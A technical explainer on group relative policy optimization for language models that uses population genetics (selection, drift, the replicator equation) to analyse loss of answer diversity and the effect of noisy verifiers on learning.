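# Selection, Drift and the Loss of Diversity in Group-Relative Reinforcement Learning of Language Models

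## Group-relative training and the terms of population genetics

Group-relative reinforcement learning trains a language model by having it answer the same question several times. A program scores the answers, and the training step makes the better-than-average ones more likely and the rest less likely. Developers use the method mostly for mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the result. It raises accuracy, but it also tends to make the model repeat the same few ways of solving a problem, while others that used to work become rare or disappear. Since 2025, several groups of researchers have described this loss of diversity with the mathematics of population genetics, the branch of biology that studies how gene variants spread through a population or die out.

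The usual setting is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. In the older practice of learning from human feedback, Wolfe explains in *GRPO++*, the reward comes from a second model trained on people's preferences. With verifiable rewards, it comes from a fixed rule. A program checks the model's final answer to a mathematics problem against a known solution, or runs the model's code against a set of tests, and typically gives 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. Two correct solutions therefore both earn 1, even if they use quite different methods.

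### One training step

*DeepSeekMath* (Shao et al., 2024) introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The "policy" is the model's probability distribution over answers to a prompt. The standard algorithm until then, proximal policy optimization, needed a second network, often about as large as the model itself, to estimate the expected reward. GRPO replaces that network's estimate with the average reward of several answers to the same prompt. According to Wolfe, most open-source reasoning models are now trained with it.

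A step begins with sampling. For each prompt the current model writes $G$ answers; each answer is a rollout, and the $G$ rollouts together are a group. The experiments in *DeepSeekMath* used 64 rollouts per question. Olmo 3, a more recent open model, used 8 for each of 64 prompts. The checker then gives every rollout a reward $r_i$, and the algorithm turns rewards into advantages by normalizing within the group:

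$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{\sigma_r}$$

where $\bar r$ is the average reward in the group and $\sigma_r$ is the standard deviation of its rewards.

In a group of eight answers with two correct, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.25 \times 0.75}$, about 0.43. Each correct answer gets an advantage of $0.75/0.43$, about +1.73, and each wrong one gets about −0.58. The eight advantages sum to zero. If only one answer were correct, its advantage would be +2.65, so dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to whichever outcome is rare in the group. A variant called Dr. GRPO omits this step because it inflates the advantages on questions that are very easy or very hard for the model. With two correct answers, Dr. GRPO's advantages would be +0.75 for each correct answer and −0.25 for each wrong one.

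Next comes the update. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, write its core as

$$\Delta\theta = \eta\,\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} A_i\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, $\eta$ for the learning rate and $\pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)$ for the probability of answer $y_i$ to prompt $x$. The gradient is the direction in parameter space that raises the log-probability of that answer fastest. A positive advantage moves the parameters along it, and a negative one moves them the other way. Every token (word or word fragment) of a rollout carries the same advantage, so the sound steps in a failed solution get the same push downward as the mistake that sank it.

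Working versions of the algorithm add a limit called clipping. Let $\rho$ be the ratio of a token's probability under the model being updated to its probability under the model that wrote the rollout. The algorithm maximizes the smaller of $\rho A$ and $\text{clip}(\rho, 1-\varepsilon, 1+\varepsilon)\,A$, where the clip function replaces any ratio outside the range with the nearest endpoint. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, the objective stops increasing once the ratio rises above 1.2 if the advantage is positive, or falls below 0.8 if it is negative. The limit is proportional to the token's original probability. In an example Wolfe relays, a token at probability 0.01 reaches the upper limit at 0.012, while a token at 0.9 can never reach it because the limit would be 1.08. If a token's probability has moved against the sign of its advantage, the full gradient still applies and pushes it back. Clipping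 matters only when several updates reuse the same rollouts. In *DeepSeekMath* the model took a single update per batch, so the ratio was always 1 and clipping had no effect.

The original objective also included a KL penalty, with coefficient 0.04, for moving the policy away from a reference policy, usually the model before training. Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one distribution lies from another. Practice has since moved away from this penalty. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) omits it to encourage exploration, and *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026), on mathematical reasoning with tools, also leaves it out. *Smaller Models are Natural Explorers for Policy-Level Diversity in GRPO* (Xu, Ren and colleagues, 2026) still includes it in its statement of the method. Without the penalty, nothing in the plain objective pulls a fading way of answering back toward its old probability.

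An important property of the normalization for diversity is that a group contributes no update when its eight answers are all correct or all wrong, because each reward then equals the mean and every advantage is zero. (The standard deviation is also zero, so implementations add a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. A KL penalty, if there is one, still acts.) Let $p$ be the wrong-answer mass, the total probability that the policy gives to incorrect answers on a prompt. The probability that a group of size $G$ is uniform, meaning all correct or all wrong, is then $p^G + (1-p)^G$. For groups of eight, this is about 10% when $p = 0.75$, 43% when $p = 0.1$, and 92% on a very hard question with $p = 0.99$.

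Some recipes deal with the waste by filtering. *Reasoning Curriculum* keeps only groups with at least one correct and one incorrect answer, so every group in the batch provides a signal. Filtering cannot create a signal on problems the model never solves. It also does not distinguish between correct answers, so eight correct answers by eight different methods still give the same zero signal as eight copies of one answer.

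### Types, selection and drift

An experiment that Peter Buri reported in 1956 illustrates the vocabulary of population genetics. He kept many small, isolated populations of fruit flies. Slides from the University of Mainz (2013) give the data for 105 of them, each held at 16 flies for 19 generations. Buri followed two variants of one gene, which he could tell apart by the flies' eye colour. Each fly carries two copies of the gene, so each population had 32 copies, half of each variant at the start. He founded each new generation with flies taken at random from the previous one.

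The two variants are types, and a type's share of the 32 copies is its frequency. Fitness is the rate at which a type leaves copies of itself, and selection is the systematic change in frequency that follows when fitnesses differ. Buri's variants were close to equal in fitness, but their frequencies still changed through drift, the random change that occurs because a random sample of parents seldom matches the population it comes from. A type that reaches a frequency of 1 has gone to fixation, and one that falls to 0 is extinct. Without mutation or migration, both outcomes are permanent.

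Drift has a standard idealization, the Wright-Fisher model. Bovier and Kraut (2026), in *Stochastic individual-based models*, give its simplest version: a population has a fixed number $N$ of individuals of type $a$ or type $b$, and in each new generation every individual picks one member of the previous generation at random and takes over its type. If $a$ has frequency $x$, the number of $a$-individuals in the next generation follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in $N$ tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability $x$. On average the frequency stays where it is. The variance of one step is

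$$\text{Var}(x_{t+1} - x_t) = \frac{x_t(1-x_t)}{N}$$

For 32 gene copies split evenly between two types, the typical change in one generation is 2.8 copies, or 0.09 in frequency, and the chance of landing on exactly 16 again is only 14%. With 3,200 copies, the typical change in frequency drops to 0.009. Rare types are the most likely to be lost. A type with a single copy out of 32 disappears in the next generation with probability $(31/32)^{32}$, about 36%, even though it is no worse than its rival. Because drift does not change the expected frequency, a neutral type's chance of eventual fixation equals its present frequency, which is 1 in 32 for the single copy. Population size affects the rate of drift but not its eventual outcome (Deffner, Kandler and Fogarty, 2022, *Effective population size for culturally evolving traits*).

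A population can drift faster than its head count predicts. One measure of variety is the chance that two gene copies drawn at random differ. In the Wright-Fisher model, this chance shrinks on average by a factor of $1 - 1/N$ per generation, where $N$ is the number of copies. With 32 copies, it should fall from 0.5 to about 0.27 after 19 generations. Buri's flies lost variety faster than that, and slides from the University of Mainz show that a curve for 23 copies, which ends near 0.21, fits the measurements better. The effective population size is the size of the ideal Wright-Fisher population that drifts as fast as the real one, so Buri's 32 copies had an effective size of roughly 23. The effective size falls below the head count when some individuals leave far more offspring than others, or when the population temporarily shrinks. Deffner and colleagues describe a population of 1,000 that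 dropped to 10 for one generation and then recovered. Over ten generations, its effective size is the harmonic mean, $10/(9/1000 + 1/10)$, or about 92. They study traits that people learn from one another, and the same arithmetic applies because these traits are also copied in finite numbers.

Selection enters the Wright-Fisher model as a bias in the choice of parent. If each $a$-individual is $1+s$ times as likely to be picked as each $b$-individual, the expected frequency of $a$ in the next generation is $x(1+s)/(1+sx)$. An advantage of $s = 0.1$ takes a type from 0.5 to about 0.524. With 32 copies, that gain of 0.024 is barely a quarter of the typical random change in the same generation, so a better type can easily lose ground for a while or even die out. With 3,200 copies the gain is well above the noise. Selection and drift are of comparable strength when $s$ is around $1/N$, and Bovier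 and Kraut show that for larger advantages the randomness drops out in the limit of a large population. What remains, for any number of types, has the form of the replicator equation:

$$\frac{dx_i}{dt} = x_i\,(f_i - \bar f), \qquad \bar f = \sum_j x_j f_j$$

Here $f_i$ is the fitness of type $i$ and $\bar f$ is the average fitness of the population. A type grows if it is fitter than average, and its growth is proportional to its share. The term in brackets has the same form as a GRPO advantage before the division, which is a reward minus a mean. For this reason, Rad and colleagues liken GRPO to natural selection, treating recurring ways of answering as the types and reward as their fitness. It follows from the equation that the logarithm of the ratio $x_i/x_j$ changes at the rate $f_i - f_j$, so the ratio between two equally fit types stays constant, however much both gain from the decline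 of a third.

Geneticists use "drift" to mean random change from finite sampling, but in the theory of stochastic equations it means the deterministic term. Bovier and Kraut remark that genetic drift "ought to be called genetic diffusion". Rad and colleagues use the word in the deterministic sense when they describe how the wrong-answer mass moves. Below, "drift" always has the genetic meaning, and the deterministic term is called the mean flow.

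### Measuring what is lost

Entropy measures how widely a distribution spreads. For outcomes with probabilities $\pi_i$ it is

$$H = -\sum_i \pi_i \log \pi_i$$

which is zero when one outcome has all the probability and $\log K$ when $K$ outcomes are equally likely. Four equally common methods of solving a problem have an entropy of 1.39 (in natural logarithms). If one of them grows to 97% and the others shrink to 1% each, the figure is 0.17. It matters a great deal what the outcomes are. Engineers usually watch the entropy of the next token, which Wolfe describes as a proxy for exploration during training. Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar (2026), in *The Reasoning-Creativity Trade-off*, work with entropy over whole solutions, and they point out that even this is blind to content: a hundred rewordings of one proof count as a hundred outcomes.

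The other common measure, pass@k, is the probability that at least one of $k$ sampled answers is correct. On a single prompt it equals $1 - (1-p)^k$, where $p$ is the probability that one sampled answer is correct, and a benchmark reports the average over its prompts. A model that always solves one of two problems and never the other has a pass@k of 0.5 for every $k$. A model that solves each problem 30% of the time scores lower at $k = 1$, with 0.3, but higher at $k = 8$, with 0.94. The pass@k curves of real models also cross. Xu and colleagues found that a model with 4 billion parameters overtook one with 8 billion on competition mathematics once $k$ reached 32, and they take this as a sign that the smaller model's solution strategies are more varied.

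Pass@k does not quite support that reading. On any one prompt it depends only on $p$, the total probability of a correct answer, so it does not change if four correct methods shrink to one while $p$ stays the same. Pass@k drops when the model loses its last working method, but detecting the loss of the second-best method when $p$ is unchanged requires a measure that distinguishes between methods.

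Training can narrow a model's answers through selection or through drift, the accidental loss that comes from finite samples. Wrong answers are selected against because they earn less reward, but correct answers all earn the same, and researchers disagree about why their variety shrinks. Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar conclude that GRPO is neutral among correct answers, so only drift can reduce their variety. Rad and colleagues derive the opposite from the same algorithm, finding that the correct method that starts out most common systematically gains on the others until it replaces them. These accounts could be tested by repeating the training many times from a starting point where one method makes up 60% of the model's correct answers. Under selection, that method should take over in essentially every run. Under pure drift, it should take over in about six runs out of ten, and larger groups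 should slow the loss of variety.

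## In what sense a model's policy is a population

Both accounts treat a language model's policy as a population of answers, but they differ on how that population changes. *The Hive Mind is a Single Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2024) states that picking a random individual from a population is equivalent to sampling an action from a policy. Suppose a model solves a problem by algebra 60% of the time, by geometry 30% of the time, and guesses the other 10% of the time. Its policy corresponds to an infinitely large population with those shares, and a group of eight rollouts is a small sample from it. Rollouts don't reproduce, but the training step makes similar answers more or less likely, so the shares change as if some types had reproduced more than others.

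Some researchers define the population differently. *Direct From Darwin* (Grimmer, 2026) treats it as a set of weight vectors, and a GRPO run has only one. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (Gao, Shi and colleagues, 2026) treats the group as the population, because it studies rewards that depend on the other answers in the group, such as a bonus for being different. It proves that, with such rewards, subtracting the group mean penalizes an answer for raising the rewards of the other answers, with weight $1/(G-1)$. This penalty is zero when a checker scores each answer on its own, so a type's fitness then does not depend on the other answers in the group, except through division by the group's standard deviation.

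### From token sequences to modes

A model rarely writes the same long answer twice, so whole token sequences make poor types. Rad and colleagues group answers into modes, which are recurring ways of answering, such as a standard solution path. A length limit makes the set of possible answers finite. Each answer belongs to exactly one mode, and a mode's probability $\pi_i$ is the sum of the probabilities of its answers. Each mode as a whole counts as correct or incorrect. Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar treat each answer as its own type and use a separate function to measure how similar two answers are.

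Turning this description into a theory of training requires four assumptions. A few modes must cover nearly everything the model writes in response to a prompt. Each prompt must be its own population, unaffected by training on other prompts. Each mode must have its own adjustable logit, a number $\theta_i$ that sets the mode's probability through the softmax function, $\pi_i = e^{\theta_i}/\sum_j e^{\theta_j}$. The training steps must be small enough for a smooth curve to approximate them.

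The strongest of these assumptions is that each mode has its own logit. A network's actual logits are for next tokens, and no single parameter represents a mode such as "solve it by geometry". Rad and colleagues call their mode logits "effective logits" and treat them as coordinates that summarize the mode probabilities.

### Two flows

Let $A_i$ be the average advantage of answers in mode $i$, and $\bar A = \sum_j \pi_j A_j$ the average over the whole policy. When the model samples mode $i$, the gradient of its log-probability is $1-\pi_i$ for that mode's own logit and $-\pi_j$ for every other logit $j$. Averaging over what the model might sample gives the expected change in each logit:

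$$\Delta\theta_i = \eta\,\pi_i\,(A_i - \bar A)$$

The factor $\pi_i$ reflects how often the model samples the mode. The expression looks just like the replicator equation, and *Evolution of Societies via Reinforcement Learning* (2024) derives the same one for learning in games. But it describes the movement of the logits. For small steps, the softmax turns a change in logits into a change in probabilities by the rule

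$$\Delta\pi_i \approx \pi_i\Big(\Delta\theta_i - \sum_k \pi_k\,\Delta\theta_k\Big)$$

so the mode's own probability enters a second time. Combining the two formulas gives the softmax-gradient flow:

$$\frac{d\pi_i}{dt} = \eta\,\pi_i\Big[\pi_i(A_i-\bar A) - \sum_j \pi_j^2\,(A_j-\bar A)\Big]$$

In the matrix $C = \text{Diag}(\pi) - \pi\pi^\top$, $\text{Diag}(\pi)$ has the mode probabilities on its diagonal and $\pi\pi^\top$ contains all the products $\pi_i\pi_j$. Multiplying a list of numbers by $C$ subtracts their average under the policy from each number, then multiplies each result by its mode's probability. Sampling applies $C$ once and the softmax applies it again, so the flow is $d\pi/dt = \eta\,C^2A$.

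A natural-gradient step cancels one of the two copies. It moves each logit by $\eta A_i$, however rare the mode is, and the result is the replicator equation:

$$\frac{d\pi_i}{dt} = \eta\,\pi_i\,(A_i - \bar A), \qquad\text{or}\qquad \frac{d\pi}{dt} = \eta\,CA$$

The extra factor matters most for rare modes. Suppose a mode starts at 1% and has an advantage of 1 over its only rival. With $\eta = 1$, it reaches 50% in 4.6 units of time under the replicator equation, but takes 54 under the softmax-gradient flow, where its logit barely moves while the mode is rare. Two modes with equal advantages also keep their ratio under the replicator equation but generally not under the softmax-gradient flow. The dispute about correct methods begins with this difference.

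The two flows use different measures of distance between policies. A plain gradient step increases reward the most per unit of straight-line distance in the logits. The natural gradient instead uses the Shahshahani metric, which statisticians call the Fisher information metric. Under this metric, the squared length of a change is the sum, over modes, of the squared change in probability divided by the current probability. Raising a mode from 0.50 to 0.51 adds 0.0002 to this sum, while raising one from 0.02 to 0.03 adds 0.005, or 25 times as much. For small changes, the squared length is about twice the KL divergence between the new policy and the old one.

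Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar adopt this metric from the start, while Rad and colleagues analyze plain gradient steps. This difference leads them to opposite conclusions about correct methods.

### A KL-limited step is not a KL penalty

In their comparison of the two flows, Rad and colleagues label the softmax-gradient flow "GRPO" and the replicator equation "GRPO with KL regularization". The second label is easy to misread, because the KL term behind it only limits the length of a single step. At each update, the new policy is the distribution $q$ that maximizes

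$$\sum_i q_i A_i - \frac{1}{\eta}\,\text{KL}(q\,\|\,\pi)$$

where $\pi$ is the current policy. The solution multiplies each mode's probability by $e^{\eta A_i}$ and rescales the total to 1, which for small $\eta$ is a step along the replicator equation. Since $\pi$ is updated every time, the anchor moves with the policy, and nothing pulls a shrinking mode back. If two modes start level, with an advantage gap of 1 and $\eta = 0.1$, their ratio is about 22,000 to 1 after 100 steps.

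The usual KL penalty, by contrast, uses a fixed reference policy. If the advantage gap stayed at 1 and the penalty had coefficient $\beta$, the ratio would settle at $e^{1/\beta}$ times its value in the reference, or about 7 times for $\beta = 0.5$. Rad and colleagues analyse this penalty separately and find that it stops the wrong-answer mass from reaching 0 or 1. Neither this penalty nor clipping turns GRPO's plain gradient steps into natural-gradient steps, and clipping never takes effect when the steps are small enough.

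### Older links between learning and selection

Grimmer points to an equation from the 1970s in which Russell Lande expressed selection as a kind of gradient ascent. In it, the change in a population's average traits equals its matrix of trait variances times the gradient of log mean fitness. The replicator flow has the same form, but the matrix of trait variances is replaced by $C$, which is the covariance matrix of a single draw from the policy.

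In learning theory, the link goes back to Cross learning. When an action earns a reward $u$ between 0 and 1, this rule moves the action's probability a fraction $\alpha u$ of the way towards 1 and shrinks all the others by the same fraction. On average, an action's probability changes by $\alpha\pi_i(u_i - \bar u)$, which is a replicator step. *Experience-replay Innovative Dynamics* (2025) includes the formal version for two players, in which the path of Cross learning converges to that of the replicator dynamics as $\alpha$ goes to zero. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) credits the theorem to Börgers and Sarin in 1997. Cross learning changes probabilities directly, without a softmax, so the action's own probability enters only once. The replicator equation also has a discrete form, which multiplies each share by its fitness and rescales. *Generalized Thompson Sampling for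 Sequential Decision-Making and Causal Inference* (2013) notes that this form corresponds formally to Bayesian inference, with shares as prior probabilities and fitnesses as likelihoods.

Hennes, Morrill and colleagues (2019) compared the two flows in *Neural Replicator Dynamics*. The discrete replicator equation is equivalent to Hedge, an algorithm that adds each action's payoff to its logit, while softmax policy gradient also multiplies each action's update by that action's probability. They tested both on matching pennies, a game in which the learner wins by choosing the same side of a coin as its opponent. The opponent played heads for the first 40% of the rounds and tails for the rest, and the learner could also forfeit a round, which always lost. Hedge's shortfall against the best fixed choice stayed constant however long the game lasted, while that of softmax policy gradient grew in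 proportion to the number of rounds. By the time tails became the better choice, it had become so rare under softmax policy gradient that its logit could hardly rise. For the same reason, a way of answering that training has made rare would recover slowly even if reward began to favour it.

Hennes and colleagues addressed this by changing one line of the algorithm to skip the gradient through the softmax. Softmax policy gradient and Hedge are still easy to confuse. For example, a table in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* lists softmax policy gradient as the reinforcement-learning counterpart of multiplicative weights, which is another name for Hedge.

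### How small the steps need to be

Of the four assumptions, the assumption of small steps causes the least trouble. If a mode at 50% gains 0.1 in its logit, the exact softmax and the linear approximation both put it at 52.5%. With a gain of 1, they give 73% and 75%. When Gao and colleagues simulated clipped updates that reused each batch up to eight times, the policies still ended within 0.074 of the predicted resting points, measured as the sum of the absolute differences in probability. The resting points of the two algorithms they compared were 0.50 to 1.10 apart. Larger steps mainly affect the timing, but they also amplify sampling noise.

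### Prompts share weights

A real network has no separate table of logits for each prompt. It follows from the GRPO update that one step changes the log-probability of any answer $y$ to any prompt $x$ by approximately

$$\Delta \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x) \approx \frac{\eta}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} A_i\;\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\cdot\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x_i)$$

where $y_i$ is a sampled answer to a training prompt $x_i$. The dot product measures how far the two answers depend on the same weights in the same way. For prompts to be isolated populations, it would have to be zero whenever $x$ and $x_i$ differ.

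Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, give an example in which this fails completely. They fine-tuned a 1-billion-parameter model to answer multiple-choice questions under two names, each about half the time. "Alice" answered correctly if the question carried label A and refused if it carried label B, and "Bob" did the opposite. They then applied reinforcement learning only on questions with label A, rewarding correct answers. The model came to answer as Alice almost every time. Its accuracy rose from 0.40 to 0.63 on label A and fell from 0.40 to 0 on label B, although the questions under the two labels were identical.

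If the prompts had been separate populations, accuracy on label B would have stayed at 0.40, because the model never trained on that label. Instead, selection acted on the whole package of behaviour that went with a name. The result also held with twenty such packages and six labels. Training on three labels selected the one package that answered on all three, and accuracy on the other labels dropped to zero.

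The researchers deliberately built in this coupling, so the experiment does not show how strongly ordinary mathematics prompts affect each other. The takeover was less complete when the two policies differed in the language of their reasoning instead of a name. After training on label B, the model still sometimes reasoned in English and occasionally answered correctly on label A.

Gao and colleagues' experiment is a milder case. They had a 9-billion-parameter model answer four-option prompts with a single letter, so they could read its policy directly from its logits. The reward was a fixed value for each option (1, 0.5, 0.2 or 0) plus a bonus for differing from the rest of the group. They trained on 128 prompts for 500 steps. In all 12 runs with an exact prediction, the policy ended within 0.018 of the resting point for a table of four logits.

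This is good evidence that a large network can behave like the simple model. But prompts that Gao and colleagues held out of training ended with the same policies, so the four letters behaved like one population across all the prompts. The experiment also cannot show which flow the network followed, because both flows come to rest at the same points under these rewards. When several correct modes earn the same reward, training can come to rest at many different points, and which one it reaches depends on the path.

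Because all prompts share the same weights, a mode's fitness is an average over the prompts on which it competes, and a mode can spread on a prompt where it has no advantage. Sharing weights also weakens drift. If the model's preference for algebra is shared across 64 prompts in a batch, with eight rollouts each, then 512 rollouts contribute to each update of that preference, and a calculation based on groups of eight overstates the drift.

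### Optimizers change the geometry

The plain flow assumes plain gradient steps, but developers normally train language models with Adam, which divides each parameter's step by the typical size of that parameter's recent gradients. In a table with one logit per mode, the model samples a rare mode in any one step with probability of about $G\pi_i$, so the average push on its logit is roughly proportional to $\pi_i$ and the root-mean-square push to $\sqrt{\pi_i}$. Adam divides the first by the second, so the logit moves at a rate roughly proportional to $\sqrt{\pi_i}$. If one mode is 100 times rarer than another, its logit therefore moves about 10 times more slowly under Adam, 100 times more slowly under plain gradient steps, and no more slowly under the replicator equation.

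This result may not carry over to a network, where Adam rescales individual weights that many modes share. No one seems to have published a measurement of the flow that Adam produces in a GRPO run. Grimmer shows that stochastic gradient descent and several approximations of natural-gradient descent faithfully simulate evolution once a particular kind of random noise is added, but that Adam also needs a change to its momentum term. His populations are made of weight vectors, so his result does not settle how answers compete.

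With small enough steps, expected reward should rise under all of these geometries, so it is fairly safe to predict that poorly rewarded modes will lose probability. How long this takes, and what happens to modes with equal rewards, depends on the optimizer.

### What counts as one type

The replicator equation gives the same result however finely we divide answers that earn the same reward. If we split a mode with 40% of the probability into two halves of 20%, each half grows at the same relative rate as the whole. The softmax-gradient flow lacks this property because it squares the probabilities, and $0.2^2 + 0.2^2$ is half of $0.4^2$.

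In Rad and colleagues' equation, the choice of clustering affects how fast the wrong-answer mass moves but not its direction, so their claim that the results do not depend on which reasonable clustering one chooses holds only for the direction. The speed is proportional to the concentration of the correct modes (the sum of their squared shares) plus the same quantity for the wrong modes. With one correct mode and one wrong mode, the total is 2. If each is instead divided into 100 equally common variants, the total falls to 0.02, and the predicted learning is 100 times slower for the same model and rollouts. The appropriate division therefore depends on the network, specifically on which answers' probabilities rise and fall together when its weights change.

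The way answers are clustered into types can also change the predicted outcome. Suppose a model uses algebra and geometry equally often, and algebra succeeds 95% of the time and geometry 80%. If training can separate sound attempts from failed ones, there are four types, a sound and a failed version of each method. Under the replicator equation, the failed attempts disappear, the two sound types keep their ratio, and algebra ends up with 54% of the answers. If each method instead has a fixed failure rate, there are only two types, with fitnesses of 0.95 and 0.80, and algebra takes over. An experimenter who saw one correct method replace another in every run would have to rule out this ordinary selection before attributing the takeover to the softmax.

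### New variants come from generalization

Neither flow has an equivalent of mutation, which supplies a biological population with new types whether or not they are useful. A mode with zero probability stays at zero, and Rad and colleagues conclude that this kind of training cannot reliably extend a model beyond what it could already produce. But a softmax never assigns a probability of exactly zero, so in practice an "extinct" mode is one the model is very unlikely to sample.

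Such a mode can still come back through generalization. Under the formula for shared weights, a step also changes the probability of unsampled answers whose gradients overlap with those of sampled ones. A technique that succeeds on one problem can therefore become more common on another where the model almost never used it. Unlike mutation, this process favours variants that resemble whatever has just earned reward. An entropy bonus is closer to mutation because it spreads probability without regard to content. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* pairs a softmax update that includes such a bonus with the replicator-mutator equation, which adds mutation to the replicator equation.

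Extinction on a single prompt is therefore less final than the Wright-Fisher model implies, as long as the mode survives on related prompts. But generalization can eliminate a mode even where it was succeeding. In Barzdukas and colleagues' experiment, Bob disappeared from the label-B questions, which only Bob had been answering.

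## Selection between right and wrong answers

If a checker rewards correct answers and not wrong ones, selection should move probability from the wrong modes to the correct ones. Rad and colleagues work out how fast this happens and how unreliable a checker must be before training moves probability the other way. For each prompt, they track only the wrong-answer mass $p$, the total probability of wrong answers.

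### With a perfect checker

Suppose a prompt has one correct mode and one wrong mode, and a single logit $z$ sets the probability of the wrong one, $p = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. The gradient of the log-probability with respect to $z$ is $1-p$ for a wrong answer and $-p$ for a right one. The model gives wrong answers with probability $p$, so the expected change in the logit is

$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta z] = \eta\,\big[\,p\,(1-p)\,f_{\text{wrong}} - (1-p)\,p\,f_{\text{right}}\,\big] = -\eta\,p(1-p)\,(f_{\text{right}} - f_{\text{wrong}})$$

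where $f_{\text{right}}$ and $f_{\text{wrong}}$ are the average advantages of right and wrong answers. A small change in $z$ changes $p$ by $p(1-p)$ times as much, which gives

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = -\eta\,[p(1-p)]^2\,(f_{\text{right}} - f_{\text{wrong}})$$

(With a separate logit for each mode, the speed doubles, which only changes the unit of time.)

The gap between the two advantages depends on $p$. In a large group, the mean reward is $1-p$ and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. A right answer then has an advantage of $\sqrt{p/(1-p)}$ and a wrong one $-\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$, and these differ by $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. With a quarter of the answers correct, for example, the gap is 2.31. Putting the gap into the equation gives

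$$\frac{dp}{dt} = -\eta\,[p(1-p)]^{3/2}$$

The speed is highest at $p = 1/2$, when the model gets the question right half the time. It is 4.6 times lower at $p = 0.9$ and about 127 times lower at $p = 0.99$. Learning is slow at the extremes because the model rarely samples one of the two outcomes and the softmax responds weakly. GRPO's division by the standard deviation partly offsets this. Dr. GRPO skips the division, so the gap is always 1, the exponent is 2, and learning at $p = 0.99$ is about 640 times slower than at the peak. Under the replicator equation, the exponent would be 1/2 and learning would be only five times slower. All three versions peak at $p = 1/2$, which Rad and colleagues note agrees with earlier experiments in which models learned most from prompts of intermediate difficulty.

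The equation has an exact solution. The quantity

$$\varphi(p) = \frac{2p-1}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}$$

falls at the constant rate $\eta/2$, so the time between any two levels of accuracy is proportional to the difference in $\varphi$. Going from 1% correct to 10% takes a difference of 7.2, while going from 10% to 90% takes only 5.3. Late in training $p$ is close to $4/(\eta t)^2$, and doubling the number of steps cuts the remaining errors to a quarter.

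When there are several correct and several wrong modes, the speed also depends on how concentrated probability is within each group. The most common wrong mode loses probability fastest, so the remaining wrong answers spread out evenly across modes, which slows their removal. With one correct mode and ten equally common wrong ones, the total probability of wrong answers falls at little more than half the speed it would with one wrong mode.

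### With a checker that makes mistakes

Real checkers make two kinds of error. A false positive is a reward for a wrong answer, as when unit tests miss a bug. A false negative is a correct answer that earns nothing, for instance because the model wrote 1/2 and the checker expected 0.5. Let TPR, the true-positive rate, be the share of correct answers that pass, and FPR, the false-positive rate, the share of wrong answers that pass. Their difference is

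$$J = \text{TPR} - \text{FPR}$$

Statisticians call it Youden's index, after W. J. Youden, who introduced it in 1950 for rating diagnostic tests.

A correct answer now earns TPR on average and a wrong one earns FPR. Subtracting the group mean removes whatever the two have in common and leaves the difference, $J$. GRPO then divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which is $\sigma(p) = \sqrt{q(1-q)}$, where $q = \text{TPR}\,(1-p) + \text{FPR}\,p$ is the share of all answers that pass. The gap in advantage is therefore $J/\sigma(p)$, and the wrong-answer mass follows

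$$\frac{dp}{dt} = -\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma(p)}\,[p(1-p)]^2$$

Every factor except $J$ is positive when $p$ lies strictly between 0 and 1, so the sign of $J$ alone determines whether $p$ rises or falls. If $J$ is positive, the wrong-answer mass $p$ falls towards 0 from any starting point in that range, and the model learns. If $J$ is negative, $p$ rises towards 1 and the model unlearns. At $J = 0$ the mean flow is zero, and only drift changes $p$.

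$J$ differs from the checker's overall accuracy. A checker might pass every correct answer and 70% of the wrong ones. If the model is wrong 87% of the time, this checker misjudges 61% of the answers, and only about one reward in six goes to a correct one. But $J$ is 0.3, so training still improves the model. Another checker might reject every correct answer and pass 1% of the wrong ones. On a question the model gets wrong 99% of the time ($p = 0.99$), this checker judges 98% of the answers correctly, but $J$ is −0.01, so training makes the model worse.

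Most checkers in use have a $J$ well above zero. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, cites a rule-based checker that rejected 10.4% of correct answers on a mathematics benchmark and passed no wrong ones, which makes $J$ about 0.9. A language model judging the same benchmark passed 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of correct ones, for a $J$ of 0.5. These figures can change as the model being trained improves. One verifier without reference answers rejected 68% of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% from a strong one. The equation still holds if $J$ changes during training, but a favourable value at the start then does not guarantee the outcome.

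Grading errors barely affect which questions the model learns most from. If false positives and false negatives are equally frequent, the model still learns most from questions with $p = 1/2$. If $J$ is 0.3, this peak moves to about 0.56 when all the errors are false negatives, and to about 0.44 when they are all false positives.

### A test on Python problems

Rad and colleagues tested the prediction by training Qwen2.5-3B, an open model with 3 billion parameters, to write Python programs. They used 10,239 problems for training and 594 for validation, and used unit tests to check whether each program was correct. During training they randomly flipped the test results at chosen rates, independently for each rollout. Each group had 8 rollouts, there was no KL penalty, and a run lasted 1,410 steps, or two passes through the training problems. They ran every setting five times and measured validation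 accuracy with the uncorrupted tests, decoding with the most likely token each time. Before training, the model solved about 12.8% of the validation problems.

| $J$ | Correct programs rejected | Wrong programs passed | Accuracy after training | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 50% | 60% | 0.16% | −12.6 |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% | +0.6 |
| 0.3 | 70% | none | 16.0% | +3.2 |
| 0.3 | none | 70% | 14.6% | +1.8 |
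| 0.7 | 10% | 20% | 18.6% | +5.8 |
| 1 | none | none | 20.8% | +8.0 |

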